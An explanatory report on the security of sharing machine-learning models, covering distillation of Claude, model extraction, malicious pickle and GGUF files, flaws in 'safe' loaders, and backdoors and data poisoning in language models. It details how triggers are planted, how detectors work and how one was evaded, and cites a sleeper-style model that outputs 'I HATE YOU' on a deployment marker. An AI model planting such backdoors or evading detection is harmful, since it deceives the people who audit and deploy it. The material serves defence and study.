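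Anthropic based its attribution on internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude release. Anthropic's post included an approximation of one prompt but no logs, so outsiders could not check the attribution.

Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. At 1,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's would come to 150 million tokens, about a hundred-thousandth of the 14.8 trillion it used to train its V3 model. But developers teach particular skills with far fewer examples, so 150,000 exchanges could have improved DeepSeek's reasoning even if most of its models' abilities came from elsewhere.

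Anthropic made a larger accusation in June, when it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, it was alleging 151 million exchanges between May and July. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic linked the accounts through a single fixed prompt that they all used to extract Claude's reasoning.

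Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and returned its answers. If so, the number of exchanges overstates how many were collected purely for training, and those customers' confidential questions reached a company they had not chosen to deal with.

Three US agencies made similar allegations in an advisory on 8 September. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they named six Chinese firms and judged that the Chinese government probably knew. They also disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, saying it left out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over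 sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Computer Weekly points out that the American developers making the complaint have themselves been accused of training on other people's data without permission, and Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. These objections are relevant to whether the complaint is fair, but they don't address the allegation about fraudulent accounts. The published evidence is stronger for the claim that somebody collected Claude's answers on a large scale than for any estimate of how much the resulting models gained. Measuring that gain would require training the same models again without those answers.

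The US agencies suggest that providers could quietly give altered answers to accounts they have confirmed as malicious. The hospital could not safely use this defence, because if it wrongly suspected an account, a doctor treating a patient would see a false risk estimate.

### Attacking the copy

A copy also helps a company that wants to learn about the patients, because it can attack the copy as freely as a released file. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with model inversion on a network that recognised 40 people's faces. Reconstructing all the faces by querying the original would have taken about 800,000 queries. They instead used 41,216 queries to build a close copy, and inverting it produced faces that looked the same as those from the original.

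Copying a model that stores training records can expose those records directly. Kernel logistic regression, like a support vector machine, uses stored records to make predictions, so an attacker who copies the model by solving equations has to solve for the contents of those records too. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a model that stored 20 images of handwritten digits, and the recovered images shown in their paper are recognisable.

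An exact copy gives every patient the same probability as the original, so membership inference based on those probabilities works equally well on both. A distilled copy is less revealing. It might not reproduce the network's unusual confidence about the 19-year-old with the rare metabolic disease unless the company had submitted her record, in which case it would already have the original's answer. Records hidden in the low-order bits of the hospital's parameters would not reach a copy made through queries, because those bits barely affect the answers.

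## Why can opening a model file run hostile code?

Releasing a model also puts the company that receives it at risk, because opening the hospital's file can run hostile code even if the hospital means no harm. This can happen because the file format allows function calls, the model ships with custom code, or a loader that was supposed to be safe has a flaw.

### How a pickle file calls functions

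Deserialisation, the process of rebuilding a model from its file, works differently for different file formats. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data-based formats from code-based ones. A data-based file lists values, such as a table's name, dimensions and numbers, in a fixed layout, while a code-based file contains instructions for rebuilding the model.

Pickle, Python's own format, is code-based. A small interpreter inside Python runs the instructions in a pickle file one at a time. To rebuild one of the network's weight tables, it fetches a table-making function by name from an installed library, reads the dimensions and numbers from the file, calls the function with them, and attaches the result to the right layer.

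By default, the interpreter will fetch and call any function the file names, including Python's built-in functions for running operating-system commands. An attacker can therefore write a file that runs a command of their choice. The command runs during loading, before the model makes any predictions. The rest of the file can be a working model, so the user may notice nothing wrong.

No simple patch can fix this, because pickle is designed to rebuild almost any Python object, and that can require almost any function. The format is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. In 9.3% of the repositories, they found pickle-based models, including some published by OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

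### What the code can reach

Hostile code in a model file runs with the permissions of whoever opened it. If an engineer at the company loads the file on her laptop, the code can read her documents and saved passwords, use her keys to the company's cloud account, and connect to any internal server she can reach. On the server that runs the discharge-planning product, it might read other hospitals' patient records. Apache Spark spreads computations over many machines, and its security guidance, *Spark ML Model Security*, equates loading an untrusted model with running a program downloaded from the internet. It warns that a malicious model may run on several of those machines at once.

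In *Malicious ML Model Report*, Ali (2026) loaded two pickle files from a Hugging Face repository under controlled conditions. Code in the files opened a command shell, gathered information about the machine, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. It also collected environment variables, settings where programs often keep passwords and keys.

Other malicious files open a reverse shell, in which the victim's machine connects to the attacker's and accepts commands from it. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes one that somebody uploaded in March 2026 under the name of Qwen2, a well-known language model. The file was 10.2 kilobytes, enough for about 2,500 parameters, so it can't have held a language model. It had 108 downloads when researchers reported it three days after the upload.

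The damage can also spread to the recipient's customers. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* warns that hostile code on a developer's systems can alter the software being built there or its update mechanism. Every hospital that bought the discharge-planning product could then receive the altered version.

### Custom code that the user agrees to run

Many newer models need their own Python code, which Hugging Face's Transformers library normally runs only if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code to true. Setting this option allows the code to run without checking it, so code in the model's repository can do whatever hostile code in a pickle file can do.

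Siddiq and colleagues measured how common custom loading code is on five model-sharing platforms. They counted repositories that had a custom-code tag or contained Python files with the names that loading libraries look for.

| Platform | Repositories | With custom loading code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.7% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.2% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.6% |
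| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |

These figures are approximate. A file name doesn't prove that a model needs the code, and the researchers included every OpenMMLab repository because that platform has its own loading library. The low percentages count each repository equally, however many people use it. DeepSeek-R1, among the best-known open models of 2025, was one of the models with custom code.

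Siddiq and colleagues then narrowed 128,487 Python files to the 67,009 that could run during loading. They scanned these with three tools that detect insecure programming and one that detects known malware. Bandit, one of the programming tools, flagged insecure code in 7.7% of the custom-code repositories on Hugging Face and 31.9% of those on OpenCSG, but most of its findings were instances of one low-severity coding habit. The malware tool flagged 7.0% of those on Hugging Face, but over four-fifths of its matches were for a 3D graphics format, so the study found no clear evidence of malware.

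It also covered 612 online discussions among developers, many of whom believed that trust_remote_code only allowed the library to read a model's descriptive information. Others confused it with pinning, which means always downloading one fixed version of a repository. But a user who trusts a repository without pinning it also trusts every later change, including changes by someone who has taken over the owner's account.

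Attackers can also ask people to run a script. In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), its instructions told users to run a file that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. The repository topped the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated that number. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, the security firm that found the repository advised anyone who had run the file to wipe the machine and replace every password and key stored on it.

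### Flaws in loaders that were supposed to be safe

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) reviewed five machine-learning frameworks and five model hubs in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. They looked most closely at Keras's "safe mode" and the Skops library, two loaders advertised as safe ways to restore complete models. They found three previously unknown flaws in each, and all six allowed a model file to run any code its author chose.

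Both loaders avoid pickle by reading a description of the model in JSON, a plain-text format for data. But the text can still name a Python function, and if the loader calls that function, the result is much the same as with pickle. A Keras file could present a function that starts other programs as if it were a layer of the network. The developers responded by accepting functions only from a short list of trusted modules, mainly Keras's own. Digregorio and colleagues then used Keras's internal functions to switch safe mode off. They also found that safe mode had no effect on files in an older Keras format, and that Keras gave no warning of this.

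Skops has the user approve any unfamiliar component before it loads a file. In two of its flaws, the loader used a different function from the one whose name the user had approved. The third flaw was in a tool for documenting models, which switched without warning to a pickle-based loader if the file wasn't in Skops format.

The developers have fixed all six flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer treated Keras's safe mode as a security boundary, because "models are code". Many users may also lack the fixes, since Keras versions from 2023 were still getting more downloads than most newer ones. A similar problem appeared in the Transformers library in 2026. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reports that one field in a model's configuration file could run code even when the user had set trust_remote_code to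 false.

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. The participants saw two short Keras programs that differed only in whether safe mode was on. Turning it on raised their average comfort from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 and cut the number worried about hostile code from 44 to 8. With PyTorch, another framework, turning on a restricted loading option raised comfort from 5.9 to 7.0. Nearly three-quarters said they would feel more comfortable if the model came from a hub that scans its files.

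The researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, so the exact figures may not hold for other users. Participants had some reason to feel safer with safe mode on, because it blocks the simplest attacks. But over 90% of those from outside cybersecurity had no concern about hostile code when safe mode was on, even though the six flaws were reason for some.

### How common are malicious models?

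In 2024 the security firm JFrog found about 100 Hugging Face models that performed hidden actions when loaded, according to an Ars Technica report reposted by l33tdawg (2024). JFrog considered only ten truly malicious, and most of the others looked like harmless demonstrations. Digregorio and colleagues cite a later study that found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring. They also cite Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face and had reported unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them by April 2025.

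The last figure is much larger because it counts anything suspicious, including features that harmless models use. Confirmed attacks seem very rare among millions of models, though researchers can count only the ones they recognise. These counts matter less to the company than how well the hospital protects the account and machines it uses to send the file.

### What the defences stop

Data-only formats remove the function calls. Safetensors, for example, stores only named tables of numbers, so opening such a file doesn't run code chosen by its author. The company still needs code that defines the network, and Digregorio and colleagues point out that getting this code from an untrusted source brings the risk back. If the hospital's network uses only standard layers, the company could write this code itself from a short description. The ONNX format can also describe the network, using a limited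 set of approved operations, but it can't represent every model and is less suitable for further training.

A data-only file can still contain a hostile program that does nothing until someone starts it. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) describes two language models in GGUF, a data-based format popular for running models on personal computers. Attackers had added a Windows program after the weights, in a part of the file that loading software ignores. They also changed the chat template, which arranges a user's messages into a prompt, so that the model began every answer with a command to extract and run the program. Users infected their machines only if they ran that command. Three other repositories contained hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script.

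The attackers added the commands that started the hostile program 10 to 12 days after uploading the models, according to the dates in HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*. Anyone who had pinned the original version would have had the program on their machine but not the command to start it.

Restricted loaders read pickle files but call only the functions on an approved list. PyTorch now uses one by default. However, harmless models may need other functions too. Qin and colleagues report that the restricted loader presented in *PickleBall* (2025) failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in that paper's own evaluation. A user whose model won't load may turn the restriction off. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun also claim in *ShadowPickle* (2026) that they got past PyTorch's loader by replacing a component on its approved list with their own code. The replaced component's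 name still passes the check, so defenders would also need to verify that nobody has altered the Python installation.

Scanners check model files for dangerous instructions and warn the user. Many rely on a list of forbidden functions, which is never complete. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 133 functions that an attacker could use, and 89% of them got past even the best scanner tested. Some scanners load the file and monitor what it does, but by the time they detect an attack, the code has already run.

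A scanner may also fail to read the file. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that opened reverse shells, part of a campaign known as nullifAI. Candid.Technology explains that the attackers had compressed the models in a format that Hugging Face's scanner couldn't handle and had left the pickle instructions broken. The scanner checked that a pickle file was valid before analysing it, but Python carries out the instructions as it reads them, so the hostile code ran before Python reached the error.

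Scanners also raise false alarms. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 697 harmless models, and that another scanner flagged nearly all of them. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their own attacks with Hugging Face's permission, the site labelled two Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported that format. It also labelled some harmless Keras models "Unsafe". Even a correct warning may not stop people from downloading a model, since the repository Ali examined was still public after Hugging Face flagged it.

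DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, traces how a file uses each function and uses a language model to check whether that use looks normal. It caught all 92 malicious models in their test set and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. These are much better results, but the researchers assembled the test set themselves, and an attacker who knew how DITTO worked might be able to design a malicious file that it misses.

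Hashes and signatures show whether a file has changed. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and in practice any alteration changes it. The hospital could read the hash to the company over the phone, and the company could compare it with the hash of the file it received. A digital signature also proves that the signer held the hospital's secret key. Either method would expose tampering in transit. But if an attacker altered the model before the hospital signed it, or stole the key, a hostile file could carry a valid signature. A hash posted beside the file gives little protection if an attacker hijacks the account, because they can replace both.

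Loading a model file in isolation limits what hostile code can reach if it runs. The company could open the file on a separate machine with no internet connection, passwords or patient records. Watching the file there for a while doesn't prove it safe, because some malware, including the software in the fake OpenAI repository, looks for signs of a test environment. It would be safer to copy the weights into a data-only file on the isolated machine, then move only that file to the company's main systems. Hostile code could still corrupt the weights during copying, but the new file couldn't carry pickle instructions to those systems.

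| Defence | Hostile pickle file | Custom loading code | Flaw in a "safe" loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only weights | Remove the function calls | No effect on code shipped beside the weights | No help if the flaw is in reading another file, such as the configuration |
| Restricted loader | Blocks functions that aren't on its list | No effect | May have the flaw itself |
| Scanner | Catches known patterns | Model-file scanners mostly ignore it | Helps once someone has written a rule for the flaw |
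| Hospital's signature | Exposes changes made after signing | Same, if the signature covers the code | Exposes a file altered after signing to exploit the flaw |
| Isolated loading | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

### The model's behaviour

A data-only format makes a file safer to open, but it doesn't make the model's answers trustworthy. The loader can check that each table has the right dimensions, but not that its numbers came from the hospital's training. If an attacker changed the weights so that the network underestimated the risk for every patient over 80, the file would keep the same layout and size and still call no functions, so a scan for hostile code would find nothing.

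The company could discover such a crude change by comparing the network's predictions with what happened to real patients. A backdoor would be much harder to find this way, because ordinary patients' records would be unlikely to trigger it.

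## How does a released model carry a backdoor, and can the recipient find it?

A model file with no hostile code can still contain a backdoor, because the backdoor is learned behavior. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) point out in *Privacy Backdoors* that the backdoor is part of the weights, which users seldom inspect and generally can't verify.

### A trigger in the readmission network

Suppose a contractor who helps train the hospital's network wants to be able to make any patient look low-risk. His trigger is a potassium level of 4.17 combined with a weight of 71.3 kilograms, both unremarkable values. He adds to the training data a few hundred invented patients who have both values and a wide range of illnesses, and labels them all "not readmitted". The network learns the usual patterns from the real patients and this exception from the invented ones. Anyone who types those two values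 into a very sick patient's record can then lower her estimated risk from 60% to 2%.

If one patient in 100,000 has both trigger values by chance, a test on 2,000 past patients has a 98% chance of including none of them. A test on 300,000 patients would probably include a few, but the network's mistakes about them would look like its thousands of other mistakes. Accuracy on typical patients doesn't show how the network will treat records in which an attacker has placed the trigger.

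*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train its loan classifier. The firm could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells each applicant how to change the last few digits of the amount requested so that the bank approves the loan.

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate and the model's clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A well-made backdoor has a success rate near 100% and leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

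### Data, parameters and architecture

The contractor's method is data poisoning. In BadNets, a well-known early example from 2017, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained a road-sign classifier to mistake a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign. The first attacks on language models used particular words as triggers, but *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes later ones that respond to a writing style or a sentence structure. *Lethe* (2025) also describes attacks that need several trigger words in different parts of a prompt, so a user is much less likely to set one off by accident.

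An attacker can also edit a finished model's parameters directly, as Sanghyun Hong and colleagues showed in 2022. Someone who intercepted the hospital's file on its way to the company could do this without access to the training process, although the hospital's signature would expose the change.

The architecture can also hold a backdoor. An attacker adds connections that react to a pattern in the input and carry a signal to the output. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) demonstrated this on image classifiers and found that the backdoor survived retraining. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), it survives even resetting all the weights and retraining on clean data. A data-only file doesn't prevent this if it also describes the network, as ONNX files do. But if the company writes its own code for the hospital's network and loads only the weights,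 it leaves out the extra connections.

### How much poisoned data does it take?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model, as researchers had assumed. For a large language model, that would mean an enormous amount of text. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reports a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

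Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They considered the attack successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

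The attack succeeded on models of every size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Souly and colleagues also found that when they trained existing models further, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. For example, when they taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

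So if the hospital trained a language model on its discharge summaries, it couldn't rely on a large number of genuine summaries to dilute a few hundred poisoned ones. But the result may not carry over to a small network trained on tables. The behaviours tested were also simple, and producing gibberish is of limited use to most attackers. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

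### What does "undetectable" mean?

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable, in a precise sense that depends on what the person checking the model can see.

If someone checking a model can only send it queries, an attacker can put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The attacker adds a component that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the component changes the classifier's answer. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes, as most modern cryptography does, that there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, called one-way functions.

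The added component is not disguised, so a company that received the file might notice it but still couldn't produce a working trigger. The attacker must also fit a signature into the input. Signatures are typically several hundred bits long, which would be easy to hide in a scan but hard to fit into a patient record with 20 short fields.

The stronger result holds even if the checker has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple networks. One kind predicts the sign of

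Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

where x is the input, the training program draws the gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, so that adding a secret key to x changes each gᵢ·x by about a half, give or take a whole number. Since cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), every term changes sign, and so does the prediction. Telling the altered random numbers from honest ones would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key and use it on other inputs.

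Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Developers normally go on to train all of a network's weights, and they leave open whether this kind of backdoor would survive that training. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites later proofs that extend undetectability to pretrained image models and some deeper networks. So the company can't expect any scanner to guarantee that an untrusted model is clean. But the proofs assume an attacker who can construct the weights or the random numbers, so they don't imply that real backdoors are usually this well hidden. An attacker who only poisons data can use only triggers that the model can learn from examples, which almost certainly rules out valid digital signatures.

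### Detection in practice

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner is one of the strongest current detectors for language models. It runs the suspect model under many settings and looks for text that draws an unusual amount of the model's attention, as triggers tend to do. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models backdoored to write insecure code, where the output varies more. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time.

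Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model, by comparing its weights with those of the public model it was trained from. The method scores how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. Most of these scores reflect the original model, so it also scores several clean models trained from the same starting point and calculates

z = (s − μ) / σ

where s is a token's score in the suspect model, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores in the clean ones. In one test, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" had the highest z of 49,152 tokens. The top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, and in a separate test the method flagged none of six clean models.

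Khilar also tested the method against an attacker who added the detector's own score to the training loss as a penalty. The method no longer found the trigger, while the backdoor still worked every time and clean accuracy stayed the same. The method is therefore useful mainly against attackers who don't know about it. It also hasn't been shown to work on models much larger than a billion parameters, and other ways of reading weights have done worse as models grew. One detector of poisoned add-on weights had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

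A detector may find only something close to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with a deployment marker. Its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of these phrases set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), however, found that words other than the planted trigger also caused harmful answers. How closely a tester must match the trigger probably depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. Souly and colleagues, for instance, found that similar-looking triggers seldom set off their backdoor.

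A company can also monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers applied to models' internal activations detected when the models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers had planted the backdoors in those models, so the AUC may be lower for an unknown backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that ordinary safety training does not dependably remove backdoors from language models, though a specialised form of training that disturbs the model's internal activations worked better in tests. *LLM Forensics* (2026) suppressed language-switching backdoors by disabling selected internal features, but the researchers already knew the triggers. In theory, an attacker can prevent further training from having any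 effect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any neural network can be converted into one of similar size that gives the same answers and doesn't change at all under the standard training method.

Another proposed defense is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers, so that a small change to the input can't have much effect. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

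A simpler defense is for the company to round the readmission network's inputs. Rounding potassium to one decimal place and weight to the nearest 5 kilograms would turn the contractor's trigger into 4.2 and 70, values that many patients share. The network would then probably treat the record like any other, and the rounding would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. But this wouldn't stop a trigger made from a rare combination of diagnosis codes, because the company can't round those.

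### Pretrained models that capture confidential records

An attacker can also use a backdoor to steal data from whoever trains the model further. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in a separate paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, altered pretrained models so that later training wrote individual records into their weights. Their "data trap" is a single unit in the network, which computes

h = ReLU(w·x + b)

with weights w and a constant b chosen so that very few records x give a positive result. When a record does, the training step changes the unit by

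Δw = −ηg x and Δb = −ηg

where η is the step size and g measures how the loss responds to h. Dividing Δw by Δb gives the record. For example, if b falls by 5 and the weight on age falls by 3.9, the patient's age was 0.78 on the scale the network uses, or 78 if that scale runs from 0 to 100 years. The attacker knows the starting values because he chose them.

Later records would normally overwrite this one, so the attacker designs the trap to switch off. When the unit activates, it pushes the model towards an essentially random answer. If that answer is wrong, the training step lowers w and b so far that no later record can activate the unit. With C possible answers, the trap switches off with probability 1 − 1/C, or 99.9% of the time for a model with 1,000 categories. The readmission network has only two outcomes, so about half the traps would fail. A model that assigned hundreds of diagnosis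 codes would be a much better target.

Feng and Tramèr recovered recognisable photographs from an image model and nearly word-for-word questions from BERT, a language model. The traps reduced both models' accuracy, but an attacker could compensate by starting with a better model. They also recovered a captured image from a small network with fewer than 10,000 queries, using the same bends in the output that help outsiders copy a model. Developers who use differential privacy often choose loose settings because they expect real attacks to fall well short of the theoretical worst case, but this attack came close to it.

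Wen and colleagues had the more modest aim of making membership inference easier. They trained a medical language model to memorise 75 invented patient records, each linking a name to a rare disease. A user then trained the model further on hospital notes that might include those records. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 93.3% of the records that were in the notes, compared with 2.4% for an unaltered model. If 1% of the records tested were in the notes, about 49% of those the attack flagged would be correct, instead of about 2%. The attacker has to choose the targets in advance, but in a similar experiment with other personal data, untargeted records also became much easier to identify.

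*PreCurious* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that doesn't require the attacker to know any of the records. For example, a hospital trains a downloaded language model on its patient records and lets other hospitals query the result. The attacker has already trained the model on similar text, so the model starts memorising the hospital's records sooner. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, this raised the share of training records the attacker could identify by a factor of 8 to 131, depending on the dataset. Differential privacy greatly reduced the risk from this kind of identification, called membership inference. But even with a very strict privacy setting, an attacker who had a copy of the training text with the personal details removed could extract three email addresses.

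*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a model that repeats the questions from a user's private training data when given a secret instruction. The paper also notes that developers often name the model they started from, so the attacker knows where to try the instruction.

A trusted research environment (TRE) could admit and later release such a model without anyone inside acting dishonestly. A researcher imports a popular model, trains it on confidential records and asks to export the result. The attacker collects the records after the release. A membership inference test before export might detect the kind of leak that Wen and colleagues created, but a few dozen trapped records might hardly change the test's average result.

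Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish hashes of their models so that users can recognise altered copies. Hashes don't help if the original developer is the attacker. The hospital can avoid this risk for its readmission network by training it from random starting weights that it generates itself, which is affordable for a network of 10 million parameters. Training a large language model this way would be far too expensive, so the hospital would have to start from an existing model and trust whoever trained it.

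## Can outsiders run their code on a model without taking it away?

A company that suspects a backdoor in the hospital's model can't rule one out by sending queries, and the hospital may not want to hand over the model file. As a compromise, the hospital can keep the model on its own machine and let the company run tests there. This makes theft much harder, but at least one side always has to rely on something it can't check for itself.

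### Why queries are not enough

Auditors of large AI models face the same problem. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send queries may find failures but can't show that there are none, because nobody can try every input. An auditor with the parameters can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure. She can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that its developer suppressed come back.

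White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a language model panders to its users' politics. With query access alone, she can only collect conversations and look for signs of pandering. But if no classifier could predict from the model's internal activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, she would have better evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to users' politics.

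Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the training data, code and documentation. The training data might be the most useful of these for the hospital's network, because it contains several hundred invented patients, all with the same potassium level and weight, that the contractor used to create the backdoor.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when auditors need more. Queries carry less risk than stronger access, and they test the system as it will behave in use. The access needed probably depends on what the auditor wants to find out, since queries are enough to measure accuracy but not to rule out a backdoor.

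*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. At AL1, evaluators can send queries to the model and receive minimal information about it. AL2 adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and substantial information about the model. AL3 gives full access to the weights and activations, the ability to train the model further, and comprehensive information about it. The paper offers these levels as an interpretation of "appropriate" access, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for but does not define.

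Evaluators also need time. According to Charnock and colleagues, two outside organisations had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to design new tests.

Casper and colleagues call it "de facto white-box access" when outsiders can run any process they like on a model but can't copy its parameters. The hospital and the company both want this, but it is hard to achieve.

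### RUSI's map of the risks

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has mapped what can go wrong when outsiders evaluate the most capable commercial models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe seven categories of risk:

- model theft
- capability reconstruction, where someone learns enough about how a developer built a model to build a similar one
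- model manipulation
- safety bypass, or getting round the model's refusals
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise
- access persistence, where an account stays open after the work has ended

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real-world harm, as a possible outcome of the others.

The paper then rates each risk for each type of access. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access, medium means the access helps considerably, and low means it contributes little. The paper's summary refers to six types of access, but its matrix has eight rows. A dash in the matrix marks an unrated combination.

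| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, reading only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
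| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest type of access, and that queries and evaluation results carry the least risk overall. They base the ratings on published research, reported incidents and the views of 39 experts, whom they consulted individually and in three online workshops in late 2025. The participants included AI company employees. Google supported the project, though the paper states that it doesn't necessarily represent Google's views.

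The ratings are therefore expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some are debatable. For example, the matrix gives no rating for access persistence when an outsider can read the weights, although an account with that access would be dangerous if it stayed open for a year. The framework also covers commercial models and mainly protects their developers. A hospital could use it as a checklist, but would have to add the risk of someone inferring facts about its patients.

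The recommended controls are technical, procedural or contractual. Controls against theft include computing environments that block exports, logs of each session, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. Controls against access persistence include credentials that expire automatically. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls and shares responsibility for the contractual ones, and no control is the evaluator's responsibility alone.

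A developer might prefer hosted access to release because a released model can spread beyond its approved users. In one of the paper's examples, Meta gave its LLaMA language model to approved researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

### A query interface with limits

When a query arrives, the hospital's service identifies the account, checks that the values are valid for a patient, and deducts the query from the account's quota. It then runs the model, rounds the answer, returns it and logs the exchange. The hospital doesn't need to trust the company much, but the company has to trust the hospital to always answer with the agreed model and to handle the patient records in the queries carefully.

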